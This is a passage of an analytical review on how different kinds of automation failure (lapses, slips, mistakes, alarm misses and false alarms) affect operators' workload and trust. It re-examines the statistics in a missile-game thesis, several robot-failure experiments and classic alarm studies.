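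That result is shaky. When researchers compare many pairs, some will differ by chance, so they require stronger evidence for each difference. The Bonferroni correction does this by multiplying each p-value by the number of comparisons. Daronnat reports using it throughout the thesis, but the reported test statistic of 2.51 for 24 people gives a p-value of about 0.02 before correction. With four agents there are six pairs to compare, so the corrected value would be about 0.12, which is not significant.

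In the same test, a difference of 7.01 points had a test statistic of 2.51, which implies a standard error of 7.01 / 2.51 = 2.8 points. If the difference between mistakes and lapses varied about as much from player to player, its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −1 to +11 points. Handling mistakes may therefore have been much more work than handling lapses in this game, or no more work.

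### A failing agent compared with no agent

Relative to sessions that people played alone, the baseline agent lowered the Raw TLX by 8.57 points, the lapse agent by 6.35 and the slip agent by 5.46. The mistake agent lowered it by only 1.56, although it worked properly for three-quarters of the session.

Suppose that players' ratings were a simple average over the four minutes of a session, and that a faulty agent was as good as the baseline agent whenever it was working. The workload during the minute of failure, x, then follows from the session's score. For the lapse agent:

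(3 × 52.81 + x) / 4 = 55.03, so x = 61.7

This is almost the same as the 61.4 for playing alone. The table gives the same calculation for the other failures and two other measures.

| Estimate for the minute of failure | Playing alone | Lapse | Slip | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw TLX | 61 | 62 | 65 | 81 |
| Player's control time (seconds) | 25 | 21 | 23 | 30 |
| Share of missiles destroyed | 79% | 81% | 77% | 73% |

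By these estimates, playing with a dead agent was about as much work as playing alone, and playing with a dithering agent was worse. Players steered for longer with the dithering agent than alone, yet destroyed fewer missiles, as one would expect if the player and a wrong agent interfere with each other at the controls.

The estimates are rough, because the calculation multiplies any error in a session's average by four and because people don't weigh every minute equally when they fill in a questionnaire. One infuriating episode may have affected the rating of a whole session. Reversing the performance rating changes the workload figures to 57 for playing alone, 51 for lapses and 61 for mistakes. With or without this reversal, workload is higher for mistakes than for playing alone, but not clearly higher for lapses.

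### Conclusions that don't match the results

Some of Daronnat's conclusions differ from the results in the same chapter, including two about workload. The first is that players had a significantly higher workload with the lapse agent than with the baseline agent because they had to do more. None of the reported tests supports this. The difference was 2.22 points, and nearly half of it came from the ambiguous performance rating. Mental demand was slightly lower with the lapse agent (52.98) than with the baseline agent (54.96). The explanation is also doubtful, because Daronnat reports in the same discussion that players corrected the lapse agent less often than the baseline agent, though for longer. A minute of manual aiming probably adds some workload, but the experiment is too small to confirm it.

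The second claim is that the slip agent was the most taxing, but its score was 55.92 and the mistake agent's was 59.82. In the next sentence, Daronnat calls slips less taxing than mistakes, which agrees with the scores.

Daronnat predicted that mistakes would harm performance and reliance more than lapses, because mistakes are harder to detect. The thesis counts this prediction as correct because lapses led to the most changes in both, but that would be a reason to reject it. The averages do support the prediction, since the mistake agent had the lowest F1 score and the longest control time of any agent.

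The results on reliance also seem to conflict. In the abstract of the 2020 paper, Daronnat and colleagues conclude that slips harm reliance more than mistakes do. But players spent 15.25 seconds per level in control with the mistake agent and 13.44 seconds with the slip agent, so by that measure they relied less on the mistake agent.

The likely explanation is that corrections can be measured by their number or by their total duration. Players corrected the slip agent more often than any other agent, but each correction was shorter than with the mistake agent. The slip agent picks the right missile but aims beside it, so the player makes many small nudges. The mistake agent can't settle on a missile, so the player has to take over the crosshair and keep it. With invented numbers, twenty nudges of 0.65 seconds total 13 seconds, while ten takeovers of 1.5 seconds total 15. Slips then harm reliance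 more by number of corrections, but mistakes harm it more by total duration. Duration is probably the better measure of how much of the agent's job the player did, while the number of corrections may be a better measure of how often the agent broke the player's concentration.

The statistics for control time are also incomplete. Daronnat reports that players relied significantly less on the mistake agent than on the lapse agent, but the thesis leaves the p-value and test statistic for that comparison blank. For mistakes versus slips, it reports a test statistic of 2.22 and a p-value below 0.0001, although with 24 participants that statistic would give a p-value of about 0.04. The averages are still informative, but the claims of significance deserve little weight.

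### Equal trust, more suspicion

The baseline agent's trust rating was 64. The three faulty agents, which each failed for a quarter of the session, were rated between 44 and 47, all significantly lower than the baseline. Their ratings differed from one another by at most 2.5 points, and Daronnat reports no significant difference among them, so the kind of failure seems to have had little effect on trust.

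Daronnat nevertheless draws two conclusions from these small differences. The first is that people trusted the slip agent most because it clearly picked the right targets. The second, in the recommendations at the end of the thesis, is that people report more trust in agents that do nothing than in agents that act and fail. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, and the second conflicts with the ratings, where the lapse agent came last by half a point.

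The two agents differed most on the trust statement about deception, where the gap of 10.5 points was the widest of the seven statements. Players agreed more strongly that the lapse agent was deceptive (58.96) than that the mistake agent was (48.50). They also felt that the lapse agent provided less security (36.50 against 40.38), but they rated it as slightly more reliable (44.06 against 40.33). Daronnat reports no test of these differences, and the averages for deception have standard errors of about 5 points, so the differences could be due to chance.

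If the gap in suspicion is real, general irritation is unlikely to explain it, because the lapse agent was less frustrating than the mistake agent. In their written comments, players described the mistake agent with words such as "confused" (21 times) and "struggle" (14 times), and wrote that the lapse agent "sometimes stops" (37 times) or was "not working" (17 times). Players could see the mistake agent trying to do its job, even as it dithered, but they could not see why the lapse agent stopped helping and then started again, and some may have suspected that it was holding something back.

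### How the design affected the ranking

The experiment's tutorial and display made lapses easier to handle than they would be in many real tasks. The tutorial deliberately stopped the agent so that players would learn to watch for errors and take control. This gave them practice with lapses, but Daronnat describes no similar practice with a dithering or inaccurate agent. The display also made lapses easy to notice. When the agent stopped working and the player wasn't steering, the crosshair turned dark grey, and a panel that lit up whenever the agent was steering went out.

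Players only had to push the stick to take over, and they could move the crosshair as fast as the agent could. Because the agent couldn't fire, players had to follow the action even when the agent was aiming well. They therefore had almost nothing to catch up on when it stopped, and they could hand the task back by letting go of the stick. This removed most of the extra work that a lapse might create for an operator who is busy elsewhere. Players still had to aim by hand, which they had just practised for a whole session alone.

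It is less clear whether the design made mistakes seem more or less burdensome than usual. An agent that constantly moves the crosshair, as the mistake agent did, may be more irritating than one that makes a firm but wrong choice. But it is also easier to recognize, so players didn't have to check choices that looked sensible. Every missile in this version of the game threatened a city, so an agent that confidently chose the "wrong" one would still have done something useful. The game therefore couldn't test the kind of mistake that sends a hospital robot to ward 6.

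The timing of the questionnaires made the effects of the failures harder to isolate. Players gave one set of workload ratings for a session in which the agent worked properly three-quarters of the time. They rated trust after each level, and the failures always came in the second half of a level, so half of the trust ratings came right after a failure and half came after a level without one. Daronnat reports only the averages over all four levels. Separate figures would show whether players regained trust in the agent after a level without failures, and whether they did so sooner after a lapse than after a mistake.

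Finally, nothing was at stake, and four minutes with an agent is too short for boredom to set in. Daronnat cautions that the findings may not carry over to tasks that demand attention for hours or in which decisions have lasting consequences. A longer task might change the ranking, because players whose attention had drifted would take longer to notice that an agent had stopped working, and might also miss more of an active agent's errors.

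### Predictable and unpredictable errors

An earlier experiment with the same game may explain why mistakes led to more work. *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) compared agents whose errors were easy or hard to predict. Thirty people played three 90-second rounds of increasing difficulty with each of five agents. When playing alone, two reliable agents hit about 70% of the missiles, two unreliable agents hit about 30%, and the fifth was nearly perfect.

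One agent in each pair was predictable, in that its aim was always off in the same direction for a given player, for example above and to the right of the missile. The other agent's shots would have landed at random around the missile. In their first report of the experiment, Daronnat and colleagues name the wrong pair as the accurate one when they describe the calibration, but the results leave little doubt about which pair was accurate.

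| Agent | Raw TLX (converted to 0–100) | Trust (1–11) | Player's control time (seconds per round) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect | 22.8 | 10.61 | 1.02 |
| Reliable, predictable | 45.9 | 7.82 | 5.34 |
| Reliable, unpredictable | 55.1 | 6.28 | 10.61 |
| Unreliable, predictable | 69.6 | 2.16 | 24.18 |
| Unreliable, unpredictable | 73.7 | 2.17 | 27.68 |
| No agent | – | – | 25.12 |

When the agent was reliable, predictable errors lowered workload by about 9 points, raised trust and halved the time players spent in control. All three differences were significant. A player who learns that the agent always aims too high and too far right can make the same small correction each time. When the agent was unreliable, predictability lowered workload by only about 4 points and made no difference to trust, presumably because players had given up on both the predictable and the unpredictable agent.

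The workload figures in the table come from the 2021 article, which uses a 21-point scale. The thesis gives different figures for the same players, such as 51.2 instead of 45.9 for the reliable and predictable agent. Reversing the performance rating before averaging gives figures close to the article's, which is further evidence that a high performance rating meant success in that experiment. If the questionnaire worked the same way in the experiment on mistakes and lapses, the smaller gap of 2.6 points is correct.

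Predictability, rather than wrong choices, could explain that gap, because a stopped agent is easy to predict, whereas players could not tell where the mistake agent would move the crosshair next. If so, an agent with a consistent bad habit, such as always going for the leftmost missile first, might be less work for players than one that stops for a few seconds at random. The earlier experiment supports this only by analogy, because its agents made errors only in aiming.

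Working with an unreliable agent instead of a reliable one added 19 to 24 points of workload, several times the difference between mistakes and lapses. In this game, the frequency of an agent's failures seems to have affected workload much more than their type.

The unreliable agents were also sometimes worse than no agent. Players working alone destroyed 64% of the missiles, but only 58% with the unreliable, unpredictable agent, a significant drop. They also spent slightly longer steering with that agent than without one, although this difference was not significant. The mistake agent seems to have had a similar effect while it was dithering.

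### Is no input better than bad input?

Daronnat concludes from the experiment on mistakes and lapses that, "in most circumstances", an agent that gives no input is better than one whose input is indecisive or inaccurate. For indecisive input, this is reasonable advice in a task like the game. With the lapse agent, players had a better F1 score, spent less time in control and reported a lower average workload than with the mistake agent. Only the workload difference clearly lacks statistical support. The comparison with playing alone suggests that the lapse agent may be better because an agent that gives no input leaves the player free to aim.

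The evidence is much weaker for inaccurate input. Players' Raw TLX workload score was only 0.89 points lower with the lapse agent than with the slip agent, and control time differed by 0.29 seconds per level. Players trusted the slip agent slightly more and found it less deceptive. An agent that aims near the right missile still shows players where the danger is, which could be useful in a busier game.

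"Most circumstances" is also too broad a claim to base on one game in which the operator was always at the controls. If a hospital robot dithers between two corridors while the nurse is elsewhere in the building, it doesn't interfere with anyone's steering. Stopping then saves the nurse no effort, and the medicine is late either way. Stopping might still be safer, but the game provides no evidence about that.

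In one respect, the experiment may understate the case for an agent that holds back. The lapse agent stopped at fixed times, when it would otherwise have aimed well, so the player lost useful help throughout each lapse. An agent that stopped only when its uncertainty was high would withhold help that was more likely to be wrong. However, it would need a way to detect that uncertainty, and if it stopped without explanation, players might be as suspicious of it as they were of the lapse agent.

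No replication of the workload comparison is known from 2025 or 2026. Violette and colleagues measured perceived reliability rather than workload in their 2026 robot study, and they note that research on lapses is still sparse. They also cite two earlier robot studies that compared slips with mistakes. In one, the two failures had the same effect on trust, and in the other they differed only in how benevolent the robot seemed. These results fit the similar trust ratings in the missile game.

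A replication would need many more players. If people's answers vary as much as they seem to have at Strathclyde, about 65 players would give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 4.8 points in workload. If the real difference is 2.6 points, the same chance would take more than 200 players.

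## Experiments with robots that freeze or choose the wrong object

In the missile game, mistakes and lapses reduced trust in the agent by almost the same amount. But the agent that made mistakes never committed to a wrong target, and its players could take the controls at any moment. A robot arm can commit to a mistake by picking up a plainly wrong object. The largest experiment with such a robot had far more participants than the missile game, but they only watched, and nobody measured their workload.

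### Bets on a robot arm

Violette and colleagues, who work at Cornell University and the Toyota Research Institute, published this experiment in March 2026. They recruited 357 people online and analysed the answers of 326, after dropping 20 who did not finish and 11 who seemed to have let a language model write their comments. (One comment described the robot's steadiness in earlier videos before the first video had started.)

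Participants read that a robot would try to put a disposable water bottle into a bin. Each then watched one of eleven videos. The robot failed in five, failed in the same ways but then completed the task in another five, and succeeded straight away in the last. Everyone then watched two more videos in which the robot succeeded. Participants placed two-dollar bets on the robot or a coin, which gave scores from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

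In the slip video, the gripper failed to open and pushed the bottle along the table. In the lapse video, the arm froze in front of the bottle for 15 seconds and then gave up. In the mistake videos, the robot put a reusable thermos in the bin, a stapler in the bin, or a marker pen in a mug. The table shows the average change in score between the bet before the first video and the bet after it. The figure after each ± is the standard error, which indicates how far the average might be off by chance. The last column shows how many viewers of the failure-only videos gave the failure as their reason for betting against the robot.

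| First video | Robot only failed | Robot failed, then succeeded | Blamed the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | −3.40 ± 0.84 | +0.23 ± 0.69 | 14 of 30 |
| Lapse | −2.46 ± 0.87 | +1.60 ± 0.70 | 12 of 28 |
| Mistake (marker in mug) | −1.68 ± 0.82 | +1.13 ± 0.69 | – |
| Mistake (stapler in bin) | −0.67 ± 0.84 | +0.61 ± 0.69 | 3 of 30 |
| Mistake (thermos in bin) | +0.19 ± 0.90 | +1.93 ± 0.71 | 5 of 26 |
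| No failure | – | +1.31 ± 0.71 | – |

Violette and colleagues conclude that mistakes reduce perceived reliability less than slips or lapses do. The robot's average score fell more after the freeze than after any of the three mistakes, which is consistent with this conclusion.

### How much of the gap could be chance

The statistical support for this conclusion is weak. An overall test for differences among the five failures gave p = 0.034, but Violette and colleagues had registered three tests in advance, and correcting for that raised the p-value to 0.068, above their threshold of 0.05. They call this "weak evidence" when they report the test, but present the ranking without that caution in their abstract and conclusion. The test also cannot show which of the five averages differ, and they do not report a direct comparison of the lapse with the mistakes.

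A rough comparison is possible from the published averages and standard errors. The calculation is not theirs, and it gives the three mistakes equal weight:

Average mistake = (−1.68 − 0.67 + 0.19) / 3 = −0.72

Standard error = √(0.82² + 0.84² + 0.90²) / 3 = 0.49

Lapse minus average mistake = −2.46 − (−0.72) = −1.74

Standard error of the gap = √(0.87² + 0.49²) = 1.00

The robot therefore lost about 1.7 points more for the freeze than for the average mistake (p ≈ 0.08). The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss 3.7 points larger for the freeze to one 0.2 points larger for the average mistake. So the freeze was probably more damaging, but the data are also consistent with no difference.

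The gap also depends heavily on which mistakes are included. Leaving out the thermos shrinks it to 1.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.05. Against the marker alone, the gap is 0.8 points with a standard error of 1.2, which is hardly evidence of any difference.

The evidence for the claim is stronger for slips. By the same calculation, the slip lowered the score by 2.7 points more than the average mistake did, with a standard error just under 1. The slip and the thermos, at the two ends of the ranking, account for roughly four-fifths of the variation among the five averages, so the overall test mostly reflects those two videos and provides little evidence about freezing.

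The lapse differs from the mistakes more clearly in viewers' written reasons than in their bets. Twelve of the 28 people who saw the freeze video gave the failure as a reason to bet against the robot, compared with three of the 30 who saw the stapler video. If the two videos had the same effect, a difference that large would occur less than 1% of the time. However, the stapler video is the most favourable comparison for this argument, and Violette and colleagues give no count for the marker video.

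### Partial credit

The thermos result needs separate treatment because 42% of viewers took it for a success, although the bottle was still on the table. The score of +0.19 therefore partly reflects the views of people who did not notice a mistake. Violette and colleagues had originally planned the thermos as their only mistake, and added the stapler and the marker to find out how people judge a mistake they recognize.

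The betting complicates this further because participants saw their remaining payout after every bet. Those who had bet on the robot could therefore tell that the researchers counted the thermos as a failure. Violette and colleagues acknowledge that people may have bet on what the researchers would count as success, regardless of their own opinion of the robot.

A recognized mistake does less harm than a freeze, and one explanation from Violette and colleagues is that viewers give partial credit. The task has two parts, picking up an object and putting it down. A robot that drops a stapler into the bin has chosen the wrong object but put it in the right place. The robot lost more points when it put a marker in a mug, which got both parts wrong. One viewer of the stapler video wrote, "I know it is capable but not sure overall."

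They also offer two other explanations. A thermos may seem a smaller error than a stapler because it holds drinks, as a bottle does. Or people may care more about the destination than about the object. Three mistakes are too few to decide between these explanations, but a video of the robot putting the right bottle into the wrong bin could help. Partial credit predicts a smaller loss than for the marker, while the destination explanation predicts a loss about as large.

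Partial credit would also explain the score for the freeze. Viewers could see that an arm that threw away a stapler was able to grip, lift, carry and release, but they could see only that an arm that froze in front of the bottle was able to reach. Some apparently guessed that the frozen arm could not grip. When asked whether the robot had difficulty physically moving the bottle, 29% of all participants gave an answer that did not fit their video, mostly because they saw physical trouble in lapses and mistakes. Viewers may therefore have marked the freeze down partly because they suspected a slip.

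Some viewers thought that the robot with the marker was disobeying its instructions rather than lacking skill. If people come to see wrong choices as deliberate, moving smoothly might do little to improve their opinion of a robot.

### Freezes that end in success

The 15-second pause did no measurable harm by itself. When the arm froze and then put the bottle in the bin, its score rose by 1.60 points, slightly more than the 1.31 points after a video with no failure. Finishing the job made a difference of about four points after the freeze, more than after any other failure. Violette and colleagues found no significant differences among the six videos that ended in success (p = 0.543). Viewers evidently marked the robot down for giving up, and how long it stood still mattered much less.

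This helps explain a result that at first seems to contradict theirs. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people at the University of Melbourne solve six tangram puzzles with a robot. A tangram is a silhouette that players fill with seven flat pieces. The robot placed four pieces and the person placed three. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds with a piece in its gripper, put a small triangle where the parallelogram belonged, or failed to close its gripper and carried on without a piece.

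Thirty-six of the participants saw all three failures and ranked them by severity. They judged the freeze significantly less severe than the misplaced triangle or the empty gripper (p < 0.001 for each) and did not rank the other two differently. Trust ratings were also lower after those two failures than after the freeze.

However, as Tabatabaei and colleagues note among their limitations, the robot always put the piece in its proper place after freezing. The matching video in the betting study shows the arm freezing and then succeeding. Both experiments suggest that a short pause does little damage to trust in a robot if it then finishes the job. This may not apply to a robot that stops for good, which the Melbourne experiment did not test.

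The participants' comments support this reading. One wrote that "the robot just needed more time", and another compared the pause to processing time. A few disliked the pause, including one who described an awkward wait for the robot to do something. The misplaced triangle led one person to doubt their own analysis of the puzzle, and others expected it to cause problems later. Yet some called it the least severe failure because they could easily correct it themselves.

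The rules of the game may partly explain why participants judged a misplaced triangle to be a more severe failure than a freeze. Participants had to keep their hands off the pieces until the robot announced their turn, so during a freeze they only had to wait. When the robot did not correct a misplaced triangle, they had to notice it and move it themselves.

### Recovery after later successes

In the betting study, every group's average score was higher after two more videos of the robot succeeding than it had been before the first video. Of the 326 participants, 310 now preferred the robot to the coin with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. Violette and colleagues take this as evidence that a robot can restore its perceived reliability by succeeding, without apologizing or explaining.

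People whose first video had ended in failure still averaged 3.88, compared with 4.58 for everyone else. The difference of 0.70 points has a standard error of 0.13, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its cause is less clear, because the first group had watched the robot succeed only twice and the others had watched it succeed three times. The lower score may reflect this shorter record of success as much as a lasting memory of the failure. This last rating also involved no money, unlike the three before it.

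Violette and colleagues report the gap for all five failures together, so their results do not show whether a robot recovers more slowly from a freeze than from choosing the wrong object. Partial credit gives some reason to expect that a freeze would be easy to recover from. If viewers rated the frozen arm lower because they doubted it could grip the bottle, one success would remove that doubt. Two successes are weaker evidence about whether a robot that once confused a stapler with a bottle will do so again, especially if the table looks the same each time.

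A single failure is also a weak test of trust. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a study of robots for construction work, found that most participants would try again after one failure, but a large minority stopped trusting the robot after a second. Those who gave up tended to mention "two errors in two simple tasks". Violette and colleagues doubt that perceived reliability would stay high if their robot kept failing.

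### Comparisons that leave out lapses

Two other studies often come up in this discussion, but neither includes a robot that stops. *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust* (Flook, Shrinah and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 160 people in total and found no significant difference between types of error in either.

In the first experiment, 100 people built a large toy car from plastic parts while a robot gave them instructions and pointed to the pieces. For some, the robot knocked parts off the table (a slip). For others, it gave a wrong first instruction that made the last step impossible (a mistake). Errors of either kind lowered trust somewhat (p = 0.03). A randomly chosen person who saw no error would give a higher trust rating than a randomly chosen person who saw one about 63% of the time. The corresponding figure for the two types of error, calculated from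 the published test statistic, is 47%, which is nearly even. But with 33 people in each group, the true figure could be anywhere from about 33% to 61%, so either type of error could still lower trust moderately more than the other.

The second experiment used distance as a measure of trust. Sixty people watched a humanoid robot knock over a pile of objects, get the experimenter's gender wrong, or make no error, and then walked towards it until they no longer wanted to get closer. The type of error again made no significant difference, but people who had just seen the robot knock things over went closer to it than those who had seen no error. Unless knocking things over made people trust the robot more, distance probably measured something else, such as curiosity.

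Flook and colleagues acknowledge these problems. After a wrong instruction, the builders had to backtrack a few steps on a children's toy, and many of them may have enjoyed meeting a robot too much to mind. The results are a reason to be sceptical of large differences between slips and mistakes, but they are not evidence about lapses.

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, kept the failure the same and varied only its stated cause. Forty-four students went on two simulated military patrols with a partner who was supposed to guide them around hidden explosives. The partner was a four-legged robot for half of them and a human soldier for the rest. On each patrol, an explosive went off a few metres ahead after the student followed the partner's advice. The partner then said either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, or that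 it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time.

*Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Twente, reports students' average ratings of their partner's ability, benevolence and integrity on a scale from 1 to 5. After the explosion, the ability rating fell the most, from about 4 to 2.4. The stated cause then mainly affected benevolence, which ended at 3.8 after the weak sensor and 2.7 after the deliberate risk. Integrity ended at 3.8 and 3.2, respectively, while ability hardly differed, at 3.0 and 2.8. Whether the partner was a robot or a human made no significant difference.

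The choice also failed to restore integrity, so Violette and colleagues oversimplify this experiment when they say that only benevolence differed. The choice is also hard to call a mistake, because the partner that took the quick route knew the danger and accepted it, whereas a robot that throws away a thermos makes no such trade-off. Kox and colleagues show that people can react very differently to the same event once they learn its cause. A stop can also result from either a fault or a choice. A hospital robot may stand still because its motor has failed or because its software gives way to patients in beds, and a nurse in a hurry might forgive the broken motor more readily.

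### Less trust without more work

*Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping* (Chang, Torres and Stuart, 2025) is the first robot study described here to measure workload with the TLX. In its experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, nine people each wore a motorized gripper on the left arm and used it to move foam blocks. When the wearer said "close", a researcher secretly pressed buttons to close the gripper, and the wearer believed it was responding to the voice command. The wearer could also close it by bending the wrist back.

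Participants moved 81 blocks in nine rounds. The gripper worked properly in the first three rounds and the last three. In the middle three, the motor stopped after only 20% to 60% of its intended movement in 12 of the 27 grasps, and the wearer had to finish the grip by hand. Chang and colleagues call this an incomplete grasp. It resembles a lapse in that the motor stops before the job is done, but it is closer to a slip, because the gripper performs the right action incompletely and an indicator light then signals that it has finished.

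Trust fell significantly in the rounds with errors (p = 0.003). Workload, completion time and the number of dropped blocks did not change significantly. Once the gripper worked again, trust returned to its earlier level, even though the questionnaire covered the whole experience, including the errors.

So trust can fall without a matching rise in workload. This seems to be because finishing the grip took only a small wrist movement, but every premature stop was still evidence that the motor was unreliable. The pattern was similar in the missile game, where the lapse agent's trust rating was about 20 points below the baseline agent's but workload was only about two points higher.

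The lack of a significant change does not rule out an effect, particularly with nine participants. Practice may also have hidden extra work. All participants met the errors in the middle of the session, and by the final rounds they were faster and reported a lower workload than at the start (p = 0.006). If the task was getting easier throughout, errors could have added effort in the middle rounds without raising the workload score. Chang and colleagues did not test wrong actions, such as a gripper opening in mid-air, so their results cannot show whether lapses or mistakes have the larger effect on either measure.

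A mistake could also add to people's workload without reducing their trust. The people who thought the thermos belonged in the bin had no reason to trust the robot less, but in a real kitchen somebody would have had to take the thermos back out.

### Watching a freeze and dealing with one

An operator might rank the failures in the betting study differently from a viewer. Every failure cost a viewer who had bet on the robot the same two dollars, and nobody had to clean up. For a person in the room, the freeze would have left one bottle on the table. The marker may not have needed moving, since a mug is a reasonable place to keep it. The thermos and stapler failures would have left the most work, because the bottle was still on the table and another object had to come out of the bin, yet these two lost the robot the fewest points.

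Viewers who bet on the robot also had a different task from an operator's. They had to predict whether the robot would succeed next time, so a smooth movement with the wrong object was useful evidence in its favour. An operator has to decide what to do now. The nurse whose medicine is on ward 6 may accept that the robot drives well and still have to fetch the medicine.

Operators can also interrupt the robot, which changes what they learn about it. Violette and colleagues note that a person who sees the robot reach for a stapler might stop it, and would then never see it correct itself. Similarly, if an arm always resumes 15 seconds after freezing, an operator who waits will see it pause and then succeed, which did not lower people's bets, but one who takes over after ten seconds will see only that it stopped. Two people could therefore form quite different opinions of the same robot because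 one is more patient, and the less patient one would also do more of the work.

People may accept a robot's stopping more easily if they can step in. In *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), a field study, passers-by could help a robot on the street when it was uncertain. Ten participants said the robot's uncertainty made them trust it more, and six said it made little difference. Two preferred such a robot to a fully autonomous one because they liked having some control over it. But these participants had stopped out of interest and could walk away, so a nurse who has to help the same robot three times in a shift is unlikely to enjoy the control as much.

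Attention probably matters more than any of this. Viewers had just read what the robot was supposed to do and had nothing else to look at. They could hardly miss the freeze, but many still missed the wrong object. An operator who is busy elsewhere might miss both at first and discover either failure only when the job turns out not to be done. After a mistake, though, the thermos may already have gone out with the rubbish, and the operator has reason to wonder what else the robot has thrown away. A bet placed a few seconds after a video cannot measure that later loss of trust, so the betting study may underestimate the harm mistakes do over a longer period.

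## Experiments with alarms and decision aids: missing output against wrong output

Unlike the viewers of the robot videos, operators often have another task to do while an agent works. Researchers have studied this situation for decades in experiments with alarms and decision aids. Participants typically steer or search for targets while an automated aid monitors some instruments for them, and the experimenter makes the aid give either no output or a wrong one.

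Suppose a nurse's patient is on a heart monitor. A miss occurs when the monitor stays silent while the patient's heart rhythm becomes dangerous, and a false alarm occurs when it sounds because an electrode has come loose.

A miss resembles a lapse in that the aid does nothing when it should act. But a working alarm is also silent most of the time, and Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, describe that silence as signalling "all is well". A robot standing still in a corridor doesn't give a nurse that reassurance. A false alarm is a wrong output, as a mistake is, but it requires an immediate response, while a robot driving to the wrong ward places no demand on staff until somebody notices the error.

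Decision aids, which recommend a diagnosis or a choice, can also leave a visible gap where advice should be, or report that none is available. Each of these kinds of missing output corresponds to a different agent failure.

| Missing output | What the operator notices | Likely conclusion | Closest failure of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm misses a problem | Nothing | All is well | Silently skipping a step |
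| The usual advice does not appear | A gap | The aid has stopped working | Freezing in plain view |
| An adviser declares that it has no answer | A message | The operator has to decide | Stopping and reporting it |

### Missing advice and incorrect advice

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, made the most direct comparison. Their participants diagnosed problems in a simulated process-control system. One group never had an aid. The others received perfect advice for several trials before the aid failed for the first time, giving some participants no advice and others wrong advice.

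Earlier studies of decision aids had not kept people's expectations of the two errors equal. Comparing first failures avoids this problem and shows how operators respond when they are least suspicious. Players of the missile game were much better prepared because they had practised taking over from an agent that had stopped.

Correct advice made diagnoses faster and more accurate and lowered workload, and all three worsened when the advice failed. People whose advice had disappeared took longer and lost some accuracy, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

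Wickens and colleagues link the effect of missing advice to complacency (checking too little) and the effect of wrong advice to automation bias (accepting a system's output in place of one's own search and judgment). According to the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. An operator who has stopped following the readings behind the advice needs time to catch up when the advice disappears. If the advice is wrong instead, the operator may know just as little about the readings but has no reason to go back to them.

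The medical review *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* defines a commission error as following a wrong recommendation and an omission error as failing to act because the automation gave no output. Both are errors by the person, whereas Marinaccio and colleagues use the same terms for errors by the automation.

People can follow wrong advice even when they have read the evidence correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors classified breast images and then decided how to manage each case. When the AI estimate was wrong but the trainees had classified the image correctly, they changed their decision to follow the estimate 19.4% of the time. They misclassified the image but chose the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

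Accepting a wrong answer takes little work. A person who accepts a wrong diagnosis has finished the task, and somebody else may deal with the consequences later, while a person whose advice disappears has to make the diagnosis unaided. Wickens and colleagues call wrong advice the more problematic failure because of its effect on accuracy, but that effect does not show that wrong advice also created more work. In the missile game, by contrast, players could see the crosshair dithering and had to pull it back, so they felt the extra work immediately.

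### Compliance and reliance

In theory, an operator's compliance with an alarm when it sounds and reliance on its silence should be independent. If the alarm often sounds for no reason, the operator should respond to it less readily but still trust its silence. If it often misses problems, the operator should watch the instruments more closely but still respond at once when it sounds.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, and published the work in a journal the following year. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while monitoring a deliberately hard-to-read gauge to check whether its value had left a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. After some practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, each with a new range. Half of the trials contained a failure, in which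 the gauge left its range.

One group had no aid. A second had a voice alarm that was always right, a third had one that gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth had one that missed 32 failures. Both faulty alarms were right in 60% of trials, and their errors mirrored each other:

False-alarm group: an alarm was right 40 / 72 = 56% of the time, and silence 8 / 8 = 100%

Miss group: an alarm was right 8 / 8 = 100% of the time, and silence 40 / 72 = 56%

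The students knew which kind of error to expect. Those who got false alarms did not need to look at the gauge until the alarm sounded, and those whose alarm sometimes failed to sound did not need to double-check it when it did.

| Average result | No aid | Perfect aid | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error before any failure or alarm | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Sensitivity to gauge failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
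| Response time, all failures (seconds) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Response time after a true alarm (seconds) | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

The report's text gives a tracking error of 131 for the perfect aid and 98 for no aid, but also states that the aid improved tracking. The two numbers are probably reversed, and the table swaps them.

Sensitivity measures how well people distinguish failures from normal readings:

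d′ = z(share of failures reported) − z(share of normal trials reported as failures)

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who reports 90% of failures and wrongly reports a failure on 10% of normal trials scores 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56.

As predicted, students whose aid missed some failures responded to alarms as quickly as those with the perfect aid, but their tracking error was nearly twice as large, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. They caught 95% of the failures that the alarm missed, but they also reported a failure in 18% of normal trials.

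False alarms harmed both behaviours. Students with the false-alarm aid took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect aid. Their tracking error was also about two and a half times as large, even though it was measured only in the seconds before an alarm, when they could safely have ignored the gauge. Although they double-checked, they wrongly accepted 35% of the false alarms. The agreement rates that Dixon and colleagues report imply about 15 wrong responses in 80 trials with the false-alarm aid and about 9 with the miss-prone aid.

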